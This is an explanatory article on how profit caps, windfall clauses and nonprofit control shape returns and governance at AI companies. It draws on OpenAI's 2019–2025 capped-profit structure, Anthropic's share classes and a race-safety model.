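# Profit caps, windfall clauses and nonprofit control over the returns on AI company shares

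## What a share in an AI company entitles its owner to, and why some want to limit it

Profit caps, windfall clauses and nonprofit control are legal arrangements that change who gains from an AI company's success, or who runs the company. A profit cap limits the total an investor may receive to a multiple of the sum invested. A windfall clause is a proposed promise by an AI company to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large. Nonprofit control means an organisation with no shareholders of its own picks the company's directors. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, capped its investors' returns from 2019 until October 2025, and a charitable foundation now controls and partly owns the company. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a trust that elects a majority of its directors, and the company has pledged some of its stock to a fund for public purposes.

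### Money and votes

A share gives its owner economic rights and control rights. Economic rights are the claim on dividends, on the proceeds if someone buys the company, and on whatever is left if the company closes. Control rights are the power to vote, to elect or remove directors, or to block decisions. In an ordinary company, the two are proportional, so the owner of 1% of the shares gets 1% of any dividend and casts 1% of the votes. Young technology companies rarely pay dividends, so their shareholders mostly make money by selling their shares, but the price still depends on the claim to future payments.

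The law does not require the two proportions to match. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* a corporation may issue several classes of stock with full, limited or no voting rights and different terms for dividends and dissolution. Those terms can depend on outside events if the company's founding documents make clear how. A share that stops paying once its owner has received ten times the purchase price seems to fit these rules.

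Companies mostly use this freedom to keep founders in charge. In *Colon v. Bumble, Inc.* (2023), Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery described the charter of Bumble, the dating-app company. Each share carried one vote, or ten if it belonged to the founder or the investment firm Blackstone. If a company has 100 shares, someone who owns 10 of them with ten votes each has 100 votes, while everyone else has 90. Laster also noted that adding a class of non-voting stock lets insiders keep control "regardless of the level of economic ownership".

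Anthropic has taken the separation further. Its Class T shares, which belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect directors but have little financial value. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the shares, describes their financial claim as "very small". Class N shares carry a normal financial claim but no general vote. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it sold about 313 million of them to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies at $83 each, the same price the public paid for voting Class A shares (Anthropic, 2026). These buyers apparently did not think the missing vote justified a discount. They may have had reasons for not wanting a vote, as several of them are Anthropic's suppliers or competitors.

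### The legal forms, and three terms from finance

A nonprofit is an organisation without owners. It can earn money and hold shares in businesses, but it has to spend what it earns on its stated purpose. A museum that owns a gift shop can spend the shop's profits on paintings, but its trustees cannot pay those profits to themselves as dividends.

The owners of a limited partnership are called partners rather than shareholders. A general partner runs the business and is liable for its debts, while limited partners invest money and can lose only what they put in. A contract between them sets how the money is divided. Suppose ten limited partners each put $1 million into a film, and the contract gives them the first $20 million it takes in and the producer everything after that. The investors' returns are then capped at twice their money. OpenAI used a limited partnership for its capped-profit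 arm in 2019.

The producer in this example holds the residual, which is what remains after the business has paid every claim with a fixed limit. The residual is $5 million if the film takes in $25 million and $480 million if it takes in $500 million, but the investors get $20 million either way. In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders hold the residual and the lenders have the limited claims. A profit cap gives investors a limited claim like the lenders', so someone else must hold the residual. If the cap is high, the residual is worth little in most outcomes and an enormous amount in a few.

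A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with shareholders, whose directors have an extra duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police public debate, rejecting his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. By contrast, directors of a public benefit corporation need not pursue the highest price to the exclusion of the company's public purpose, according to a Delaware decision reported in Law360's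 *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). This corporate form leaves directors wide discretion and does not oblige the company to give away any money.

Dilution is the fall in a holder's percentage when a company issues new shares to others. In its recent listing, Anthropic sold about 1.42 billion new shares, of which about 1.1 billion were Class A and the rest Class N. The offer price of $83 a share implied a "fully diluted" valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which counts shares the company has promised, for instance to employees, as well as those it has issued, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That works out to roughly 18 billion shares, so someone who held 10% before the sale held about 9.2% after it. The sale did not make that person poorer, because Anthropic received nearly $118 billion before fees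 for the new shares. A holder loses money through dilution when the company issues shares for less than they are worth, and loses influence when their power depends on a percentage.

A warrant is a right to receive further shares if stated conditions are met, usually by buying them at a price fixed in advance. For example, a warrant for 100 shares at $50 each would let its holder pay $5,000 for shares worth $20,000 if the market price were $200, but would not be worth using if the price were $40. When the warrant is used, the other shareholders bear the cost because the new shares dilute their stakes. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds a warrant of this general kind. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive significant additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

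### Three kinds of device

The arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic, and those outsiders have proposed, limit what investors can receive, reserve a shareholding for charitable purposes, give some body the power to choose directors, or combine these measures. People often confuse the three in public discussion, assuming, for example, that a company under nonprofit control must also have modest profits.

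Limits on payment include profit caps and, more loosely, the windfall clause, which would take money out of the company before it reached any shareholder. Such a limit has no effect until profits are large enough to reach it. It also doesn't change who controls the company, so investors whose returns are capped could still elect every director. Profits above a cap go to whoever holds the residual claim, so the public gains only if that holder is a charity or has promised to act like one.

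A charitable foundation that owns 26% of a company has 26% of its value whether the company is worth $10 billion or $10 trillion, at least until dilution reduces the percentage. The other shareholders own the remaining 74%, with no cap on their returns, and can outvote the foundation, so a stake of that size does not give it control. The stake gives the foundation a financial interest in the company's growth. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), presents this as an advantage because the nonprofit has more to spend when the company does better. The same interest could make a foundation slower to approve a decision that is safe but expensive.

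The power to choose directors gives control over who runs the company, but it doesn't limit shareholders' returns. The OpenAI Foundation has special governance rights, separate from its shares, through which it appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company, and can replace directors at any time. All shareholders now own the same type of stock and gain in proportion as it rises, and the article *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* notes that the company can earn its investors unlimited returns while a nonprofit oversees it. A board could refuse to pay dividends, but the company would still own the money, and the share price would reflect that.

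In October 2025, OpenAI replaced its profit cap with a charitable shareholding and kept its nonprofit control.

### The case for limits and the case against

One reason to limit shareholders' returns is to distribute the gains from AI more widely. If AI systems come to do a large part of the world's paid work, income now paid as wages would go to the systems' owners, who could be a small group. Governments can tax such gains, but they may act late, and a company based in one country owes little tax in most others. A promise to limit returns costs investors little if the company makes it early, while nobody knows whether the fortune will ever exist. This argument supports limits only on extreme profits, not ordinary ones.

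Another reason is that a smaller prize should weaken the motive to race. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of dominating the market if it spends six more months on safety tests, and a 30% chance if it releases its model now. If investors stand to gain $5 trillion from dominance, skipping the tests is worth an average of $500 billion to them. If a cap limits their total to $500 billion, skipping the tests is worth $50 billion. That is still a lot of money, which suggests that a cap would reduce the pressure without removing it. Founders may also want to be first for influence or fame, which a cap would not change. OpenAI's cap did not stop it from setting off a commercial race when it released ChatGPT. It might have moved faster without the cap, but there is no way to check. Having a charity own shares in the company, by contrast, does not shrink the prize.

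The third reason is to keep a mission ahead of profit when the two conflict. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". A cap helps a little, because investors who have reached it gain nothing by pressing for more profit. The power to choose directors seems the more direct tool, since it can work long before profits become extreme, but only if the people who hold it are willing to use it.

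The argument against these limits is that they raise the cost of capital. Investors in risky companies expect most of their bets to fail and a few to pay for the rest. Suppose an investor sees a 95% chance of losing everything and a 5% chance of making 60 times the money. On average, the investment returns three times what went in. With a cap of 20 times, it returns only what went in, and the investor will want a much lower price or will put the money elsewhere. OpenAI justified its new structure by the need to raise capital and to attract and keep talented staff. It was defending its own decision, but the arithmetic supports its argument. The same reasoning applies to staff, because AI companies pay employees partly in shares, and a researcher choosing between two offers will notice if one of them has a cap.

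It is harder to say how large these costs are in practice. OpenAI raised billions of dollars under its cap, so a cap does not rule out large investments. Limits on control appear to cost less. In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's stock because it is a public benefit corporation, and shareholders generally dislike the form because it gives the board more power. Five months later Anthropic priced its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78 and raised more than any company had before in a public offering. That price may still include some discount. But Anthropic's public shareholders face no profit cap, so the sale provides very little evidence of what a cap would have cost.

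Another objection is that if limits make a company lose money and staff, the gains from AI will go to a competitor without limits, and the public could end up with less than if the careful company had kept its investors happy and won. Kreps raises a related worry about safety, asking whether American companies will loosen their models' guardrails as Chinese competitors gain ground. The objection is strongest against a strict limit that one company adopts alone, and much weaker against a limit that applies only to outcomes so large that investors barely count on them, or one that all the leading companies accept.

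### Donors who hold AI shares

These questions matter in practice to people who own AI shares because they hope to give the money away. They reason that very fast AI progress would sharply raise the value of the shares and create urgent uses for money, such as safety research or help for people who lose their jobs. The shares would then pay out when the donor most wanted funds. A profit cap would undermine this plan by limiting the payout in that scenario. If a donor invests $10,000 and the share price rises 200-fold, ordinary shares pay $2 million, while shares capped at 20 times the investment pay $200,000. A charitable shareholding reduces the donor's return far less. If the company gives a charity new shares amounting to 5% of the total, the donor's $2 million becomes $1.9 million.

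The money the donor loses may also go to good causes, so the effect depends largely on whether the recipient would spend it as well as the donor would. Anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy Anthropic's stock since November 2026, so this question no longer concerns only insiders. But the largest donors of this kind are still insiders. Anthropic's founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth, and the OpenAI Foundation's endowment, valued at $130 billion in October 2025, consists of shares in the company it controls.

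### The present size of the two companies

Anthropic is now probably worth more than OpenAI. Its shares closed at $111.78 on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), which comes to about $2.0 trillion on a fully diluted count. For the same first-day close of about $97, ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gave a value of $1.75 trillion and Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gave $1.3 trillion, probably because the lower figure counts only shares already issued. OpenAI has no public share price. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, when it raised $122 billion, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). It is now seeking up to $20 billion more at a valuation of $1.25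 trillion, but Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that it had secured only about $11 billion by the start of December and had postponed its own listing to the first half of 2027. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion at Anthropic and $10 billion at OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

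## How OpenAI's profit cap worked, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its founders and other backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI said it received only about $130 million of that, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* (2023). As a nonprofit, it could not sell shares to investors or pay researchers in stock, so in March 2019 it created a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit and moved most of its staff there.

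### Who held which claims

The nonprofit was the general partner, so its board controlled the partnership. The investors and employees were limited partners. The first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. OpenAI granted employees units under individual agreements, in place of the stock an ordinary start-up would give them. Every investor and employee had a capped claim on the partnership's payouts, and the nonprofit was entitled to whatever remained.

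OpenAI (2019) said that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no legal structure it knew of would let it raise the money while still serving its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically useful work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. It expected that success would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. If so, a cap could be generous enough to attract investors and still leave nearly everything to the nonprofit. Greg Brockman, one of the founders, wrote that "all but a fraction is returned to the world". The blogger thezvi quotes this line in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* to criticize the company's later decision to drop the cap.

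The cap limited returns but did not guarantee a minimum. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the partnership's duty to OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI also wrote that it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, to avoid a race that would compromise safety, and that investors might then receive nothing.

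### The order of payment

Much of the public evidence about the contracts comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, who accused OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the judge dismissed it after the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The court therefore did not rule on whether the cap's terms were fair to the nonprofit, although the trial brought out documents and testimony about the cap.

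OpenAI had to earn a profit before it could pay investors anything. The Economist reports that OpenAI reserved the right to reinvest everything it earned until it had built AGI, so investors could not insist on a payout even if it was profitable.

The nonprofit's board had to approve any payout OpenAI made. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on payments to investors and employees. This rule protected the nonprofit's residual from directors who would have gained by paying themselves early.

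Microsoft also gained influence over major decisions when it invested $1 billion in 2019. Those decisions, including distributions, needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the capital, according to court filings that the technology news site GeekWire examined. Microsoft had contributed 85%, which gave it an effective veto even though it had no seat on the board. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had never rejected a request for approval, GeekWire reported from the trial.

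After those approvals, the partnership would pay each holder of a capped claim a share of the money until the holder's total receipts reached its limit. Any money left would go to the nonprofit.

The calculation for one investor needs four numbers. Let I be the sum invested, m the multiple at which the cap applies, s the investor's share of distributions, and D the total that the partnership has paid out over its life. Then:

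- the investor receives the smaller of s × D and m × I
- the nonprofit receives D minus everything paid on capped claims

Suppose a partnership has a single investor, who put in $10 million with a cap of 100 times that amount and is entitled to 80% of distributions up to the resulting $1 billion limit. The nonprofit gets the rest. If the partnership pays out $500 million over its life, the investor gets $400 million and the nonprofit gets $100 million. If it pays out $50 billion, the investor gets $1 billion instead of $40 billion, and the nonprofit gets $49 billion. The cap starts to bind when total payouts reach $1.25 billion, because 80% of that is $1 billion, and the nonprofit receives everything paid out after that.

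When there are several investors, the contracts also have to settle what happens if one reaches its limit before the others. The money that investor would have received could go to the nonprofit at once, or to the remaining investors until they reach their limits too. OpenAI's announcement promised the nonprofit "any excess returns", which fits either rule. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, described the second rule. According to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), he said that under the 2023 terms the nonprofit's residual came after all the investors had received their full amounts.

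The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine imagined what would happen once every capped claim had been paid in full. In his scenario, reproduced in Willison (2023), the board sends the investors a cheque for their capped return, says goodbye, and goes back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI never came near this point. It has been losing money, so the cap probably never stopped a payment.

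### How high the caps were

The 100-fold cap for the first round is the best documented term because OpenAI announced it. TechCrunch noted at the time that the cap would affect someone who invested $10 million only after they had received $1 billion, and reported worries that the new OpenAI might be no different from other AI start-ups. In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among the court exhibits, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, remarked that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and wrote that "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

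Hood was right about nearly all outcomes, since very few investments return 100 times the money. But OpenAI had justified the cap by pointing to the rare outcome in which it built AGI.

There is less evidence about the caps in later rounds. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it negotiated the cap with each limited partner and expected lower multiples as it made progress, so no schedule tied the multiple to the company's valuation. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the 100-fold round and that later investors would have different caps. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", and interprets this as the cap for new investors.

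Microsoft's terms fit Altman's remark. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, the company's president, Brad Smith, put the return on a total investment of $13 billion at $92 billion, about seven times the money. GeekWire reported that Musk's lawyers showed the memo in court and that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the figures in testimony. The contracts called the $92 billion a "target redemption amount". Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes it as a goal in Microsoft's planning documents, but Microsoft's claim would also end once it had received that amount. Nadella objected that the return could just as well have been zero.

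The press also reported a separate order of payment for Microsoft. According to Siegler, a technology writer, Microsoft was to receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, and 49% after that. If these percentages applied alongside the figures in the memo, Microsoft would have recovered its $13 billion once OpenAI had made about $17 billion in profit. Receiving the remaining $79 billion up to its limit would have taken another $161 billion in profit. Microsoft's claim would have ended after a total of about $179 billion in profit, leaving aside any later increase in the limit.

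That calculation may be too simple, because other holders may have been paid before Microsoft. According to *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, the earliest investors and the employees were paid first, then Microsoft, then the nonprofit. Sacra also gives the employees a cap of 100 times. OpenAI never confirmed this, and had announced only that it negotiated caps with each partner separately. Sacra's account is weaker evidence than the court documents.

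Schizer's testimony is the only detailed account of all the caps together. Under the 2023 agreement, he said, OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay every holder its target amount. Microsoft's share was $92 billion, a third of the total. The nonprofit had a capped claim, separate from the residual, in return for intellectual property it had put into the partnership. The agreement valued this property at $60.8 million and allowed the nonprofit 100 times that, or $6.08 billion. That leaves about $177 billion for the other investors and, presumably, the employees. Musk's side called Schizer, so he was a partisan and perhaps paid witness, but two other figures support his numbers. Levine had estimated the caps' total at about $272 billion, as thezvi notes, and press reports from 2023 put the nonprofit's ordinary stake at about 2%, which matches $6.08 billion out of $275 billion.

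Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really 15 times as important as the nonprofit's. The comparison leaves out the residual, which would have been worth far more than $6 billion if OpenAI had succeeded on the scale it hoped for. But it does show that if OpenAI had succeeded on a smaller scale, it could have paid out $275 billion, more than all but a few companies ever distribute, and the nonprofit would have received only about 2% of it.

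OpenAI never published the partnership agreements, the multiples for any round after the first, the terms of employees' units or the full order of payment. It raised more money after 2023, and any caps it agreed with those investors are not public either, so the total may have been well above $275 billion by the end. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed the restructuring, complained in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that without the details of the caps nobody could fully assess the shareholding that the nonprofit had just accepted in exchange for its residual. The complaint holds for anyone valuing the old arrangement from outside.

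### The 20% yearly rise

In November 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, The Information, a technology news site, reported the same, and OpenAI did not acknowledge the change. The claim rested on these press reports for more than two years, until the trial produced better evidence, at least for Microsoft. GeekWire and The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* (2026) both reported that Smith's memo to the board had a footnote about a 20% annual increase starting in 2025. Luciano-Adams adds that Microsoft's target was also to rise with inflation, and that the increases would continue until Microsoft had received the full amount. Schizer described the 20% increases as applying to investors generally.

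A cap that starts at 100 times the investment and rises 20% a year reaches about 249 times the investment after five years, 619 times after ten and 3,834 times after twenty. At that rate, Microsoft's $92 billion cap would have doubled in less than four years and reached about $570 billion after ten, before any adjustment for inflation.

Some increase was arguably reasonable, because a fixed multiple is worth less the longer an investor has to wait for it. An investor who gets back 100 times the money after ten years has earned about 58% a year, but after thirty years the same multiple is only about 17% a year. Microsoft's multiple was seven, so a wait of twenty years would have given it about 10% a year, a poor return on such a risky investment. OpenAI could postpone payouts for as long as it was working towards AGI, so its investors had reason to want compensation for delay. With the increase,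 an unpaid cap grew like a debt at 20% annual interest.

Raising the caps by 20% a year would have reduced what was left for the nonprofit. Suppose the caps total $275 billion, nobody has received anything yet, and OpenAI pays out $1 trillion at once. The investors and other capped holders receive $275 billion, and the nonprofit receives the remaining $725 billion. If OpenAI instead pays out the $1 trillion ten years later, after every cap has risen by 20% a year, the caps total about $1.7 trillion, so the capped holders receive the whole payment and the nonprofit receives nothing. For the nonprofit to keep the same proportion, the amount available to pay out would also have to grow by 20% a year. Some companies grow that fast for a decade, but hardly any do for much longer.

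The rise also gave the nonprofit a reason to pay investors off early, even if the company could have put the money to good use, because each year of delay added a fifth to what OpenAI owed them. Under a fixed cap, the nonprofit lost nothing to investors when OpenAI reinvested profits and paid them later.

### Gains outside the cap

The cap limited what the partnership paid out, but not the price at which an investor could sell a claim to someone else. Khosla Ventures invested $50 million. According to Sacra, its stake was worth $4.3 billion, or 86 times the investment, at the price of a planned sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. This gain was on paper and did not depend on OpenAI distributing any profit.

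Employees could turn such gains into cash. In late 2024, the Japanese investment company SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock from current and former staff at $210 a share, a price based on a $157 billion valuation. Each seller could receive up to $10 million, according to Shibu's *OpenAI Employees Could Become Multimillionaires Next Week*. The money would come from SoftBank rather than from OpenAI's profits, so the nonprofit would collect none of it, however large the seller's gain.

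A buyer should still have cared about the cap. The limit of 100 times the investment meant Khosla's $50 million could return at most $5 billion. Anyone who bought that stake for $4.3 billion and inherited its cap could have gained no more than 16%, with a large risk of loss. The paper value makes sense only if buyers ignored the cap, received a new one with the purchase, or expected OpenAI to loosen it. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it exchanged the capped claims for ordinary shares.

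The cap did not apply to Microsoft's other income from OpenAI. Hood noted in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure, its cloud computing business, than from any capped return on the investment. OpenAI bought its computing from Azure, and Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to its own customers. Wetter testified that Microsoft had taken in about $9.5 billion of direct revenue from the partnership by March 2025. He also put Microsoft's total spending on OpenAI, including investment, infrastructure and hosting, at more than $100 billion by June 2026, so the revenue was not all profit. But an investor that is also a supplier or reseller can keep profiting from a company's growth long after its investment return has reached the cap.

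## The windfall clause: a promise to give away extreme profits

OpenAI's cap limited what each investor could receive, on terms that OpenAI mostly negotiated in private. A windfall clause would be a binding contract that applied to a company's total profits in any year when they were enormous compared with the world economy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Windfall Clause*, a topic page on the discussion site EA Forum. He suggested that shareholders keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as $1 trillion a year, and that the company share anything above it with all of humanity. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, developed this into a proposal with a payment schedule and a legal analysis. They wrote it for Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and OpenAI was one of their funders.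 An earlier, shorter paper, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), defines a windfall as profits a company could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI capabilities". The 2020 report puts the threshold at about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

O'Keefe and colleagues largely left aside who should control advanced AI. They were "not very confident" that companies should adopt the windfall clause, and published the proposal mainly to start a discussion.

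### How much a company would owe

The report gives one illustrative schedule, which works like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The dollar amounts here are based on a gross world product of $120 trillion, a round number close to the present level.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Profit in dollars | Rate on profit inside the bracket |
| --- | --- | --- |
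| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company that earned $600 billion in a year, or 0.5% of gross world product, would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the other $480 billion. That comes to $4.8 billion, or 0.8% of its profit. A company that earned $2.4 trillion, or 2% of gross world product, would owe $10.8 billion on the part between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion, and $240 billion on the rest. Its total would be about $251 billion, or 10% of its profit. Even a company that earned 20% of gross world product would owe only 34% of its profit.

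These thresholds are very high. In 2018 Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues found that only the oil company Saudi Aramco had reached the second bracket. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, so it would owe nothing even if all of that were profit.

The 1% bracket would raise little money, and is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. It is meant to get the company and the recipients used to the arrangement while the payments are small. A company that had been making these payments for years would also find it harder to argue in court that it never meant the promise to be binding. The total owed rises without sudden jumps, so a company always keeps more money if it earns more.

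Taxes could undo that last property, because the schedule counts profit before tax. Larks, a pseudonymous writer, points out in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023) that governments might raise corporate taxes steeply if AI made one company that rich. Suppose the tax rate on the highest profits were 60% and the company could not deduct its donations. An extra $100 of profit in the top bracket would then cost it $110. US tax law normally limits a company's deduction for donations to 10% of its taxable income, so such a loss is possible in principle. Larks suggests counting profit after tax instead. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively recommend letting a well-designed global tax replace the clause.

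They also sketch other schedules, in which the company would base payments on its market value instead of its profit, give shares instead of cash, or cap the dividends on each share, much as OpenAI did, and give away the excess.

### Why companies would promise early

Suppose ten companies have equal chances of earning a windfall, and only one of them will. A company that signs now promises part of a windfall it has only a 10% chance of earning. Once the winner is known, the promise would cost that company hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and it would have little reason to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore called their project time-sensitive.

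A company would get the benefits of signing immediately, while any large payments would come much later. The benefits listed in the report are goodwill from customers, less risk of hostile regulation or nationalisation, and easier recruitment. The report cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. A saving that large seems unlikely at AI companies, which compete for a small number of very expensive researchers.

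O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the cost to shareholders by supposing that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. Given a forecast gross world product of $268 trillion by then, the company would owe $488 billion a year, and they assumed it would owe this forever. They took 10% off each payment for every year of delay, because shareholders care less about distant money. The payments would then be worth $65 billion in 2019, and a 1% chance of owing them would cost $649 million. (All these figures are in 2010 dollars.) The more usual way to discount at 10%, dividing by 1.1 for each year, would give about $1.1 billion. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away $447 million in cash.

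The estimate depends heavily on how near and how likely the windfall is. For a company that today has a 10% chance of earning 2% of gross world product every year from 2032, the expected cost under the same schedule, discounted at 10% a year, is about $156 billion, or 8% of Anthropic's present market value. A board would find that much harder to approve than the sum in the report, and signing would probably have been cheapest several years ago.

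### Whether company law allows the promise

Directors of an ordinary company owe a duty to its shareholders, so a shareholder might sue to stop them giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the suit would fail in Delaware. Courts there let directors make donations that they reasonably think will benefit the company, for example by creating goodwill, as long as the amount is reasonable. Judges use the 10% limit on tax deductions as a rough guide to that amount. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the only Delaware case O'Keefe and colleagues found on this point, the court approved a settlement that included a gift to a museum, although the two sides' estimates of the gift ranged from 7% to 17% of the company's net income.

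A clause could require much larger gifts than that, since its top rate is 50%. The report argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company made it. It compares the clause with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at about $100 million. Zuckerberg exercised the options in 2012 and 2013 and made more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for the head of a $100 million company, but the grant was reasonable in 2005 because the options would probably never be worth so much.

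The time limit on lawsuits also protects the clause. Shareholders have about three years to challenge a breach of directors' duties. Under *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a Delaware case about a long-term shipping contract, that period starts when the company signs the contract and does not restart with each payment, so a shareholder who waited for the first large donation would probably be too late. A court would also hesitate to cancel the rights of a charity that had signed in good faith.

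This defence relies on the windfall being improbable. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing might breach directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent, so the legal argument weakens as AI companies grow. But OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their boards could defend a costly promise more easily than Facebook's could have.

### Who would hand out the money

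The report sketches three bodies that could receive the payments. The first is a fund whose managers, experts in subjects such as public health and economics, would give grants to the projects that do the most good for the money. To guard against corruption, the managers would live in different countries, and none could approve grants that mainly benefited their own country. The fund's charter could also give an outside party the right to sue managers who misused the money. Normally only a state's attorney general can sue them, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so.

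The second is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. With $251 billion a year, it could pay each of the world's 8 billion people about $31 annually. The trust could also buy the AI company or its technology, which would return some of the donation to shareholders. The third would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, under a board that might include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected members.

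The first design would probably do the most good per dollar. According to the report, some health programmes appear more cost-effective than cash grants. But an equal payment to everyone is easier to check and leaves less to dispute. The choice also affects whether companies would sign, because they are more willing to give up money for purposes they value.

### A model of companies deciding whether to join

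O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the gains from AI. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether the clause could also make the race to build AI safer, and whether companies would join out of self-interest. They added a windfall clause to a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

In that model, each company has a capability, which is how fast it could develop transformative AI if it ignored safety. Each company chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the company with the highest score wins the race. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A company's payoff is 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, called enmity, measures how bad a company considers a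 rival's safe win, and if e is 1, the company considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the companies know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. The runner-up's expected payoff would be just under s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) × s for staying behind. It prefers to stay behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without losing the race. With e = 0.5 and Δ = 0.2, the leader chooses 0.4, and there is a 60% chance of disaster.

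The clause adds τ, the share of its prize that the winner gives away, and d, which measures how bad companies think it is for the recipients to have that money, on the same scale as e. If d is 0, companies value the donation as much as their own profit. After a safe victory, the winner's payoff is 1 − τd, and a loser's is lower than the winner's by (1 − τ) × e. Without the clause, this gap was e, so the clause gives companies less reason to cut safety.

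If the winner of the same race gives away half its prize and d = 0.2, the leader can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.72. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65 despite the donation, because a disaster is much less likely to destroy the prize. The runner-up's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.47.

Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company can be bound by it alone. They then ask whether companies would sign before knowing who is ahead. If the winner has to give away the whole prize, there is nothing left to race for, and every company gets 1 − d for certain. Without a clause, in a race between two companies with e = 0.5 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, the model's formulas give a 23% chance of disaster and an average payoff of 0.58. The companies should therefore sign whenever d is below about 0.42.

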